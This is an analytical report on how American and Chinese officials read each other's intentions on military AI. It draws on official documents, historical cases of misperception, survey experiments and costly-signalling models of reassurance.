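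All this shows that the Pentagon means what it says about using AI, but it does not show for what purpose, since a state that feared invasion would also train drone specialists. Congress, contractors and Beijing can all read the January memo, so it is not a purely internal document. The projects that Hegseth wanted to keep secret from them are in classified annexes.

### What American officials have written and said

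Much official American rhetoric on AI is about leading or dominating. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "onerous regulations" that hold back American leadership in AI. A presidential order that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), linked leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains".

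"Dominance" could mean selling the most software, being too strong to attack, or being able to coerce other countries. The word appears so often, even in an order about domestic regulation, that it is weak evidence about any one programme. But a foreign ministry would be wrong to ignore it, because a state that seeks safety through dominance can set off the security dilemma even if it never means to attack anyone.

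The January memo contains more alarming phrases. Hegseth wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", but this is mostly about paperwork, since the phrase comes in a passage on slow contracts, hiring rules and security approvals. One of the seven leading projects is about "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". The aim of another, Project Grant, is less clear. It would change deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", which could mean moving forces around to make an enemy hesitate, or could mean coercion.

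Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This gives rivals reason to worry whatever America intends, because a badly controlled military system could start a fight that nobody ordered.

President Trump's statements in September are weaker evidence. On the 13th, reporters at an Irish golf tournament asked him whether the AI industry should slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the day before. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026)). The remark was unscripted, so it may well reflect what he thinks. But he was arguing against regulation and didn't say what winning would involve or what would happen to the loser.

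Sixteen days later Trump signed the White House's order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order mainly directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The new term covers whatever the law already defines as AI, though a reader abroad might take the title to mean a programme to build machines far cleverer than people. The president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a better definition. Trump had tried the name out at the United Nations and then in an online poll, where it won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

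The order makes American documents harder to read as evidence. An analyst in Beijing who counted official mentions of superintelligence would find a sudden jump in October, caused by a style rule. Differences in terminology are already causing confusion in diplomacy. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) records that after Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the Chinese summary said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, while the American one announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", apparently referring to the same talks.

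### What Chinese officials have written

China's legislature adopted a five-year plan for 2026–30 in March. Two of its 62 chapters deal with the armed forces. Janes, a defence publisher, reads the military part as giving priority to "intelligentised" warfare, the PLA's term for war in which AI is used throughout weapons, intelligence and command. *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, EUCLERA's English translation, promises to speed up development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities". The counter-capabilities are ways to stop an enemy's unmanned, intelligent forces.

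The plan's stated purpose is to "defend our national sovereignty, security, and development interests". Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it could use this defensive language to describe an invasion of the island. The plan also has a chapter on "national reunification", though the chapter's title puts peaceful development first. A state content with the status quo would not include such a chapter. But Beijing has wanted Taiwan for decades, and any sensible ministry has already accounted for that in its prior estimate of Beijing's intentions. The chapter therefore adds no new evidence of intent, and it is about Taiwan rather than AI.

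Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian science and industry serve the armed forces, and vice versa. The plan's chapter on it doesn't use that name in translation, but it promises better channels for the military to adopt civilian technology and requires that "all major infrastructure facilities meet national defense requirements". If planners apply this to computing hubs, every large Chinese data centre is potentially a military asset on paper. Military features at any one site would then be weaker evidence of intent, because they might only reflect compliance with the rule.

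The policy is less distinctively Chinese than its reputation suggests. In his memo, Hegseth also plans to "leverage the hundreds of billions" that private companies are investing in American AI. Chinese companies may find it harder to refuse their government, though the treatment of Anthropic may have made American companies more hesitant to refuse theirs.

The AI Plus policy that China's State Council issued in August 2025, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, reads very differently. It sets out six fields for AI: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. It covers crop breeding, elder care and housekeeping, with only a clause on using AI for "maintaining and shaping national security". The policy barely mentions the army, but this isn't very reassuring, since Beijing plans for the army elsewhere.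 Someone who read the American Action Plan but not Hegseth's memo would also miss a lot.

Different parts of the document address different audiences. Its instructions to ministries and provinces have to be usable, so they are decent evidence of what Beijing wants done. The passage that calls AI an "international public good" is addressed at least partly to foreigners, and Beijing could easily have written it whatever its intentions.

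Official vocabulary is also ambiguous. The State Council uses "intelligentization" for farm machinery and city services as well as for research, so the word alone is not a sign of military planning. The translators note that the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security," so a promise to improve it could mean preventing accidents or resisting attack.

In 2021 China published a position paper on regulating military AI. Lonergan quotes its warning that AI could lead to "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts. The warning may be sincere, since China would suffer from an accidental war as much as anyone. But China was also behind in AI at the time, which gave it an interest in rules that would slow the leader down. China's later promise to speed up the development of intelligent combat forces doesn't prove that the warning was insincere, because governments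 often build weapons that they would rather nobody had.

Each of these texts fits both kinds of state:

| Text | Benign reading | Hostile reading |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Action Plan** | Fewer rules help American companies compete | Washington wants other countries to depend on its AI |
| **Pentagon AI strategy** | A slow bureaucracy needs deadlines to keep up | The armed forces expect to start a war soon |
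| **"Whoever wins AI wins"** | An argument against regulation at home | China must never be allowed to catch up |
| **"Super intelligence" order** | A new name for the same technology | A claim to be building machines that outthink every rival |
| **Five-year plan, on the armed forces** | A large army is keeping up with drones and AI | The PLA is preparing to take Taiwan |
| **Military-civil fusion** | Sharing research and facilities saves money and helps in disasters | Civilian industry conceals a military reserve |
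| **AI Plus** | AI can help a slowing economy with an ageing population | An economy full of AI is easier to mobilise for war |
| **2021 paper** | Beijing fears an accidental war | Beijing wants to delay American weapons while it catches up |

The Pentagon strategy and the five-year plan deserve the most weight, because officials have to spend money and train people to carry them out. But they mostly describe how AI will be used. Only the Chinese plan's chapter on reunification states a goal at another government's expense, and that chapter would be there without AI. The American goal of "dominance" also concerns where other countries will stand relative to the United States, but it names no territory.

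### Is China racing towards human-level AI?

Americans debating AI often assume that the United States and China are both racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Kyle Chan disputes this in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, arguing that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, wide adoption and putting AI into physical machines. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI but says that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry have other priorities. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* takes a similar view and adds that Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they learn.

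China's AI Plus initiative supports Chan's view. Its headline targets are for adoption, with smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. None of these targets specifies how capable the best Chinese model should be.

Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing AGI. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* traces AI Plus back to a 2017 plan for China to become a global AI leader by 2030. The State Council also wants breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a developer would need to train the most powerful models. And the five-year plan promises to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". But that phrase comes at the end of an entry on brain science, after treatments for brain disease, while the plan's entry on AI lists chips, software, algorithms and data security. If the government had staked everything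 on AGI, it would probably have given it more than half a sentence, unless it wanted to keep the effort secret.

The two aims may be compatible. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that success with robots and other physical AI could, in theory, both strengthen China's economy and armed forces and put it ahead in the race to AGI.

China may emphasise efficiency and adoption because it can't get enough advanced chips, and a country in that position would do so even if AGI were its main goal. Brookings attributes the pattern to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's policy. The best test would be what China did with a sudden increase in good chips. Using most of them for cloud services for ordinary businesses would support Chan's account, while using most of them for a few enormous training runs would suggest that the account describes the effects of a shortage.

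The published texts favour Chan's reading of state policy as it is now. They provide much less evidence about what individual companies want, and none about secret projects. But settling the dispute wouldn't tell the ministry whether China was hostile. American companies pursue AGI openly, and nobody in Washington takes that as proof of aggression. Wide adoption could still pose a military threat, since an army might gain more from ordinary AI in every unit than from a highly capable model that few of its soldiers could use.

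### What doctrine can show

Military doctrine is usually better evidence than a speech, because soldiers have to learn it and may have to fight by it. It can show which jobs an army wants AI to do. Hegseth's "Agent Network" project, for example, ranges from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the last steps in finding and hitting a target. Doctrine sometimes also shows the mission, such as stopping an enemy fleet or defending a base against drones.

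Knowing the mission is not enough to know the intent, partly because armed forces plan for wars that their governments don't want. Between the world wars, American officers drew up War Plan Red, for a war against the British Empire that included invading Canada. A Canadian spy who stole the plan and took it for American policy would have been badly wrong. The existence of a plan is weak evidence of intent, but the evidence is stronger if the army often rehearses the plan and is buying the equipment it requires.

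Writings by individual officers are even weaker evidence of intent. Chinese officers write about intelligentized warfare for many reasons, such as impressing superiors, winning money for a branch of the PLA, or discussing what Americans are doing. The five-year plan adopts "intelligentization" as a general policy direction, but it doesn't endorse any one officer's theory of how to win with it. An American colonel's essay on drone swarms is weak evidence for the same reasons. An analyst who searches thousands of such articles in either language will certainly find an aggressive one.

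Doctrine can also differ from what an army does. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said the Pentagon has historically under-deployed AI. Yet it was using Claude in military operations by 2024, well before the present strategy. The Autonomous Warfare Command has a target date of October 2027 and needs legislation from Congress. If suppliers deliver new models within 30 days, the command's first manuals could describe models its units no longer use.

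### Changes that would be hard to explain as defensive

Some changes in doctrine would be more worrying than anything in these texts. One would be training large numbers of officers to use AI to govern foreign territory, for instance by policing its population and monitoring its communications, especially if the army was also buying systems to run occupied ports. An army might need some of those skills for peacekeeping, so the number of officers trained and the languages they were taught would matter.

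Another sign of aggressive intent would be letting AI *start* an attack without human approval. A ship's defences may have to act without approval because a missile arrives in seconds, and a system that can only retaliate might be meant to deter. But a state that strikes first chooses the moment, so it nearly always has time to ask a person. The need for speed would therefore be a weak reason to remove human approval from an opening strike.

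A doctrine of blinding an enemy's satellites and warning radars before the enemy had mobilised would also look aggressive, but it is more ambiguous, because a frightened state might adopt it too if it thought the first blow would decide the war. The doctrine would be stronger evidence of aggressive intent if the army was also cutting back on air defence, shelters and repair crews, which a frightened state would want to keep.

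Suppose 30% of hostile states openly trained their officers to govern conquered territory and 3% of benign ones did. Finding such training would raise the ministry's estimate of hostility from 20% to 71%. Not finding it would lower the estimate only to 15%, because most hostile states would keep such training quiet. A search of published doctrine could therefore give the ministry serious warning but never much reassurance.

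## How do governments judge a rival's intentions in practice?

The ministry can use Bayes' rule to weigh the contracts, satellite pictures, budgets and doctrine it now has, but governments have rarely worked this way. Presidents and prime ministers have often trusted their impressions of the leaders they met, while their intelligence agencies counted missiles.

### What 30,000 documents showed

The political scientist Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) to find out which evidence officials had used to judge a rival's intentions. She studied British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

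She compared three explanations. The first is that observers infer intentions from the size and growth of a rival's forces. The second is that they look at actions that carry risks or commitments, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty. The third, her own, is that attention is selective. Leaders notice vivid, personal information and whatever fits their theories about the rival, while intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, usually weapons. For each case, she checked whether assessments changed when each explanation predicted they would, and what reasons officials gave at the time.

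Carter's advisers drew opposite conclusions from the same events. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia against Somalia in 1978, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw a "larger design", while the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw "targets of opportunity". Brzezinski had recently sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant but left out Soviet military capabilities. Carter wavered until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, which he said had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else since he took office. He took the invasion personally, because he thought he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier. Vance still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive.

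Reagan, by contrast, became less suspicious of the Soviet Union. He had called it an "evil empire" in 1983, but in 1988 he said the phrase belonged to another era. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Mikhail Gorbachev's political reforms helped persuade him, but so did his liking for Gorbachev, whom he met at four summits. He was also impressed when people whose names he had privately given to Gorbachev began to receive exit permits, though this was a small concession for Moscow. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, did not change his mind about Soviet aims.

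British prime minister Neville Chamberlain came away from a meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler "could be relied upon when he had given his word". Hitler broke his word the following March by invading what remained of Czechoslovakia.

The intelligence agencies wrote mostly about weapons. American agencies that thought Soviet forces were stronger also expected Moscow to be more aggressive. The American agencies treated Gorbachev's concessions as tactics and did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan did. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned in an official estimate of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. The British Chiefs of Staff also judged the danger of war by how fast Germany was rearming, and in April 1938 they thought Germany would not be ready before January 1942.

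Yarhi-Milo does not ask whose judgement was right, and hindsight doesn't clearly favour either method. Reagan's impression of Gorbachev has held up much better than Chamberlain's of Hitler, but the Chiefs of Staff's date was more than two years too late. Sir Robert Vansittart, the top official at the Foreign Office, gave one of the best early warnings in London. By mid-1934 he had concluded, from Hitler's past actions and from what Germans were saying and writing, that Hitler was determined to change the map of Eastern Europe. Much of that evidence was talk, but it was aimed at Germans, and Hitler needed them to believe it.

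All three leaders in the study met their rivals, which probably makes personal impressions look more important than they usually are. All three governments were Western democracies, because too little can be learned from other states' archives. The study is therefore a better guide to how the United States might judge China than the reverse.

### What each would notice about AI

An intelligence agency with these habits would count chips, data centres and cooling units. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, said that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". In the Cold War, agencies were at least counting weapons. Friendly and hostile states both want as many AI chips as they can get, so counting chips does little to tell them apart. Counting the PLA's purchasing notices would also miss the wording that makes some of them informative.

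Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in the estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, then inferred intentions from those capabilities. Analysts could easily repeat this mistake with AI. An analyst who believes that China is hostile may assume that it has chips at secret sites, add them to the total, and then cite the total as a sign of hostility. Some frameworks for assessing AI risk could accidentally encourage this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) puts actors, intentions and capabilities under the single heading of "threat". An analyst who has a good count of chips but knows little about intentions will be tempted to use the count to judge intentions as well as capabilities.

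A president or prime minister would be more likely to remember a private promise at a summit or a cyberattack that closed a hospital. Suppose a rival leader promised over dinner never to use AI against power stations, and six months later engineers found an AI-run intrusion in the grid. The intrusion might be ordinary spying, or the work of an agency that didn't know about the promise. A leader who reacted as Carter did would see a personal betrayal and conclude far more than the evidence supported.

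### Fitting evidence to beliefs

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) is the classic account of how governments misjudge a rival's intentions. People tend to interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe. Brzezinski distrusted the Soviet Union more than Vance did before either took office, and each man saw the same events in Africa as confirmation of his own view.

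An analyst who is 95% sure that a state is hostile can reasonably keep that belief after one friendly gesture. If the gesture is three times as likely from a benign state as from a hostile one, the estimate should fall to 86%. But after four independent gestures of that strength, it should fall to 19%. Weinberger saw Gorbachev accept a lopsided missile treaty, leave Afghanistan, reform the Soviet political system and announce troop cuts in Eastern Europe, yet his view of Soviet intentions apparently did not change.

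That isn't conclusive proof of bias. One leader made all four decisions, so they were not independent. Weinberger also thought the sign that mattered was Gorbachev's commitment to communism. But Weinberger was still making that point in 2002, more than ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Jervis also argued that people see a rival as more unified and deliberate than it is. Observers know about the quarrels and accidents inside their own government, but they mostly see only the results of those inside a rival's government, so they mistake confusion for a plan. In 1979 reports of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba caused panic in Washington, and Brzezinski took the brigade as another sign of Soviet expansion. The panic subsided when officials realised that the brigade had been there since 1962.

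Both countries have many chances to make this mistake about AI, for instance when interpreting the American export controls of June 2026 or China's half-empty data centres. But analysts should not go to the other extreme and assume that a rival never has a plan, since Vansittart was right that Hitler had one.

### What survey experiments add

An archive cannot show how Weinberger would have reacted to a different signal from Gorbachev. Researchers can test something similar by giving different signals to randomly chosen groups of people.

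*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people who had needed the least reassurance were the most likely to become less suspicious of Iran, so the signal pushed opinions further apart. A government that gives up something valuable in a concession on AI might mainly convince the rival's doves.

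Politicians seem to differ in a similar way. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested how members of Israel's parliament respond to two kinds of costly signal: commitments that a state would suffer for breaking, and spending it cannot recover. Both affected how determined the politicians and the public thought a state was. How credible a politician found the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience.

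Advisers don't necessarily correct a leader's errors. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when new information arrived. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), by Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, suggests something similar about real meetings. It covers 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more that hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after the researchers controlled for the president's own views.

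Kertzer (2022) pooled 162 experimental comparisons between political elites and the public in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference. This weakens the objection that ordinary people are poor stand-ins for ministers in survey experiments. A more serious limit is that the Israeli and group experiments measured resolve, a state's willingness to stand firm. A state that only wants to keep its own territory may be extremely resolved, so an observer could judge its resolve correctly and still mistake its aims.

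### How Chinese and American analysts read each other

Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study in which Xiao found that Chinese military researchers consistently saw Google DeepMind's AlphaGo as an extension of American state power.

This was not a foolish judgement about capability, since Washington can buy AI from Google. But DeepMind was a London laboratory, and its success at a board game revealed almost nothing about what Washington wanted. The researchers may also have had a motive for connecting DeepMind to Washington, since a foreign breakthrough helps a funding request more if a foreign government is behind it. Patell and Guest conclude that a rival may believe American companies and the state are closely linked even where they are not.

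An American who treats DeepSeek as an arm of the PLA because its models appear in PLA purchasing notices makes much the same mistake, since the PLA can download the models without DeepSeek's permission. Americans who assume that Beijing is racing towards AGI may be making a different mistake, by assuming that China's leaders share the goals of companies in California.

Abbe (2026) describes both tendencies in a monograph on how American and Chinese observers perceive each other. According to Abbe, American observers are prone to egocentric bias, or relying too much on their own point of view, and Chinese observers to "asymmetric, adversarial perceptions". Abbe writes about competition as a whole and makes recommendations for the American national security workforce, so AI analysts in either country may behave differently.

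The evidence is discouraging for the obvious remedy, which is to imagine how things look from the other side. For *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran the same survey experiment in China and the United States. They found the kind of thinking that drives the security dilemma, especially among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed what people wanted their government to do, often towards escalation. Abbe likewise warns that the exercise, though still necessary, can amplify conflict. A person who tries it may conclude that the rival is frightened and about to lash out, or that the rival really is hostile.

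The difference between the two publics may reflect their countries' circumstances rather than a lasting national trait. China faces American chip controls and American forces near its coast, and Americans might answer as the Chinese respondents did if the positions were reversed.

*The Damocles Delusion* reports that feeling that their own country is powerful makes people see more threat in others. The evidence comes from Russian elites, an experiment in the United States and the language of American Cold War documents. If this holds for AI, its lead in computing will not reassure Washington about China, and Beijing may grow more suspicious as it catches up.

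The mistrust also predates today's AI. Yarhi-Milo quotes an account from the early 2010s in which Beijing saw American policies as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth". Chip controls fit that belief whether or not they are meant to hold back China's growth.

Some analysts in both countries, including the Fudan University researchers and Kyle Chan of Brookings, have produced more careful readings, but their work helps only if it reaches someone who will use it. Yarhi-Milo quotes the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar, who says that Reagan and his advisers, except Secretary of State George Shultz, "brushed aside" careful work on Soviet intentions.

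### Could spies do better?

A well-placed spy might hear what a rival's leaders intend. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) lists foreign leaders' intentions among the secrets that only human sources may be able to obtain, however good technical collection becomes. Mulligan is a former CIA officer now at the research organisation RAND, and the article appeared in the CIA's journal. He argues the point but does not test it against past cases.

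What an intelligence officer can learn depends largely on whom they recruit. Mulligan thinks that many people who work on AI are uneasy about its dangers and might talk for that reason. An engineer could reveal what a model can do, and perhaps that the army uses it, but would seldom know whether the leadership planned a war because, as Rosato points out, only a handful of people know such plans. Mulligan also doubts that most intelligence officers could recognise valuable technical information about AI without training.

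AI makes recruitment and meetings riskier too. Cameras may record an officer leaving a package and an agent collecting it a week later, and software can connect the two. Sources can also use language models to invent plausible reports and forge supporting documents.

Software may help catch the liars. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do less well in the field. If 1,000 strangers offered secrets to an embassy and 900 of them were lying, a system with 98% accuracy would pass 98 honest people and 18 liars. At 80% accuracy, it would pass 80 honest people and 180 liars, so more than two-thirds of the people it cleared would be lying.

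Intercepted communications have a similar weakness. Mulligan imagines a state that generates ten fake phone calls for every real one of interest. A human source might know which call was real without knowing what anyone said in it, so the two kinds of spying would work better together.

AI-assisted analysis could search far more documents than any staff can read, and could detect, for example, that a familiar phrase had disappeared from official speeches. It could also worsen an agency's habit of relying on numbers about capabilities, because software that counts vehicles in satellite pictures will produce more such numbers. The model's answer depends on the question. An analyst who asks for signs of preparation for war will get a list of them, and should also ask for signs of the opposite.

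| Source | What it could show about intent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders' meetings** | Fears and priorities that never reach a speech | Lies from a good actor, and what the next leader will want |
| **Human sources** | Private aims, and disputes among officials | Plans the leader has told nobody, later changes of mind, and the source's own inventions |
| **Intercepted communications** | How officials talk when they think no outsider is listening | Conversations in person, and real calls hidden among fakes |
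| **AI-assisted analysis** | Small changes across millions of documents | Anything that nobody wrote down, and material planted to mislead |

Leaders weigh even good secret intelligence against what they already believe. In the winter of 1938–39, reports reached London that Hitler was thinking of attacking in the west and no longer cared about good relations with Britain. Most of the Cabinet began to doubt that his aims were limited, and Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, said the reports were impossible to ignore. Chamberlain questioned them and preferred the word of his ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, who wrote in February that Hitler was not contemplating any adventures. The reports were wrong about where Hitler would move next but right about how far he was prepared to go, and German troops entered Prague in March.

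## Can a state prove that its AI programme is benign?

A government that doesn't want war has good reason to help its rivals judge its intentions correctly. Declaring that its AI is peaceful won't achieve much, because a hostile government would say the same. The peaceful government has to do something that a hostile one would be unwilling to copy.

### What a hostile state would not copy

In Kydd's two-round game, cooperating in the first round signals that a state is benign if the stakes are high enough that a hostile state won't pass up the immediate gain, but low enough that a benign one will risk cooperating. These limits depend on *t*, the chance that the other state is benign. If *t* is below one half, the first-round stakes must be between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times the second-round stakes. If *t* is one half or more, only the lower limit applies.

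| Chance that the other state is benign | First-round stakes needed, as a multiple of second-round stakes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| 33% | 0.67 to 2 |
| 80% | 1.6 or more |

Kydd is right that a suitable first step always exists in the game, but at 10% trust the two governments would have to find one worth between a fifth and a quarter of everything that follows. Nobody can value a deal on AI that precisely. In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, the players had the stakes written down for them, yet pairs of benign players still failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time at medium stakes when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign.

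If a ministry already thinks its rival is 80% likely to be benign, a hostile rival would cooperate on something small to keep that good opinion. Only a first step bigger than the steps that follow would expose its hostility.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts costly signals by when a state pays and by whether its later conduct changes the bill. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET gives AI examples of each kind:

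| Kind | How the state pays | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Tied hands** | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models |
| **Sunk costs** | Now, and it never gets the money back | Licensing rules for algorithms, large testing facilities |
| **Instalment costs** | In the future, whatever it does | Continuing checks on AI systems, tools that account for the chips in data centres |
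| **Reducible costs** | Now, but it can recover the cost by acting as it said it would | Models that are easier to interpret, alternative designs for AI systems |

Several of these measures would suit a hostile state just as well. An army planning an invasion wants weapons that work, so it would pay for testing facilities and for models that its engineers can understand. A measure signals benign intent only if a hostile state would find it harder to adopt than a benign one would. Accounting for chips is a better signal, because a hostile state is more likely to have something to hide.

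Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults, who rated from 0 to 6 how likely a country was to carry out a threat of war. With reducible costs, the average rating was 3.11 when the signal cost nothing, 4.04 when it cost a little and 4.95 when it cost a lot. For the other three kinds, a low cost was no more convincing than none. Reducible costs may be convincing because the country has an obvious reason to follow through, since doing so gets its money back.

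Promises of peace are probably harder to make believable than these threats. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a leader who backs down from a threat looks weak at home, while a hawkish public may not mind a broken promise to a rival. A state that really is ready to fight also loses nothing by making a public threat, but even a benign state becomes easier for third countries to attack if it cuts its forces to show goodwill. Benign states therefore tend to make only modest gestures, which hostile states can copy without giving up much.

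The problem is worse when the state sending the signal is growing stronger. A weak but rising state has reason to behave well until it is strong, whatever its intentions. Yoder thinks this is why American observers could learn so little from China's cooperative behaviour in the early 2000s.

It may also be unclear which issue a gesture concerns. If China agreed to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, the United States couldn't tell whether China was content with Asia's borders or only afraid of accidents.

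### Promising not to use an overwhelming advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest write that advanced AI might one day give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way by any form of power and stay in that position indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may be impossible, but a rival that expected one might attack first. They therefore ask how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival.

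Researchers have identified two obstacles to proving that a state's AI programme is benign. The power-shift problem is that a state's conduct today may be a poor guide to how it will act once it is far stronger, and the penalties that restrain it now may no longer do so. A fine that would hurt now could be trivial after years of AI-driven growth. The type-shift problem is that leaders change, and even the same leaders may want more once they can get it.

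The paper's appendices model this as a game. State A, which is either restrained or aggressive, sends a signal. State B sees it and either starts a preventive war or waits. If B waits, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side loses 10 in a war, that an aggressive A gains 50 from using the advantage and a restrained A gains nothing, and that B loses 100 if A uses it.

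If A has bound itself so that using the advantage would carry a penalty of at least 50, even an aggressive A would gain nothing by using it, and B can safely wait. The promise makes B safe by changing what A will do, but it doesn't reveal which type A is. Both types would make it, because both prefer it to a preventive war.

Sunk costs don't work as a signal in this game. To discourage an aggressive A from copying the signal, its cost would have to exceed 60, which is the gain from using the advantage plus the cost of the war that A avoids. A restrained A would rather fight a war that costs 10 than send a signal that costs more than 60. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Reducible costs work much like tied hands, provided that A stands to lose at least 50.

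Tied hands or reducible costs do separate the types in one case. An aggressive A might think that leaving its advantage unused would be worse than an early war, perhaps because rivals would catch up. If the penalty was also large enough, A would refuse to make the promise and so reveal that it was aggressive.

The type-shift problem limits how long B will wait. If *p* is the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive and uses its advantage, B expects to lose 100*p* by waiting and 10 by fighting, so it waits only if *p* is 10% or less. If A had a 5% chance of turning hostile each year, *p* would pass 10% in the third year. The appendix applies this limit to the case where tied hands restrain even an aggressive A, but a change of type would do no harm there. The limit makes sense only if the new leaders would gain more from using the advantage than they would lose from the penalty.

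So far we have assumed B is certain that A will get the advantage. Patell and Guest expect reassurance to be easier when rivals doubt this, and the calculation supports them. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that A would get it if so. B then sees only a 15% chance that A will ever be able to choose domination, and should wait unless it thinks A is more than 67% likely to do so given the choice. A rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise only has to hold until then.

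That kind of calm could end quickly. One impressive demonstration might remove most of the doubt, and promises that had been good enough a week earlier would then be too weak.

### What the United States could do

Patell and Guest propose a long list of measures, from ordinary diplomacy to devices that nobody has built:

| Proposal | How it would reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular diplomacy** | It keeps the rival's picture of American aims up to date | Talk is cheap |
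| **Respect for sovereignty in the rules that AI models learn to follow** | Models would refuse to help attack another country's independence | Such training is unreliable, and people with the weights can cheaply undo it |
| **Limits built into AI chips** | Models could not gain certain dangerous abilities | The technology may take years, and ordinary research could still produce weapons |
| **Officials with a record of restraint** | They seem less likely to start a war | Foreigners may not know the record, and power may change the person |
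| **More oversight by Congress of secret weapons and first strikes** | Politicians could object before an attack | New rules might suggest that new weapons are close |
| **Escrow** | The United States keeps many of its AI chips in another country, which can seize them if it attacks | A state with overwhelming power might take them back |
| **Active shields** | Some weapons could fire only in response to an attack | Either side might fool the sensors, and ordinary weapons would remain |
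| **Automatic degradation** | An American first strike would cut the power to American military data centres | A false alarm could be disastrous |

They think no single measure would be enough but several layers might be. Layers help only if they are unlikely to fail together, and one president could replace the officials, rewrite the models' rules and abandon the diplomacy within a few months. A law is harder to undo, but it needs careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack carried out by AI, which could involve no soldiers and end within days.

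The Pentagon's recent conduct suggests little interest in these measures. In 2026 it fought hard to stop Anthropic, a supplier, from limiting lawful military uses of its AI, and it would presumably dislike a model that refused orders on grounds of sovereignty.

"Sovereignty" is also a flexible word. A model that respected sovereignty as Beijing defines it could still help plan an invasion of Taiwan. Patell and Guest see a similar loophole for the United States, which partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as defence of another country and could describe a much larger attack the same way.

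### Moonshot's sacrifice

The Chinese developer Moonshot sent what looks like a costly signal in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

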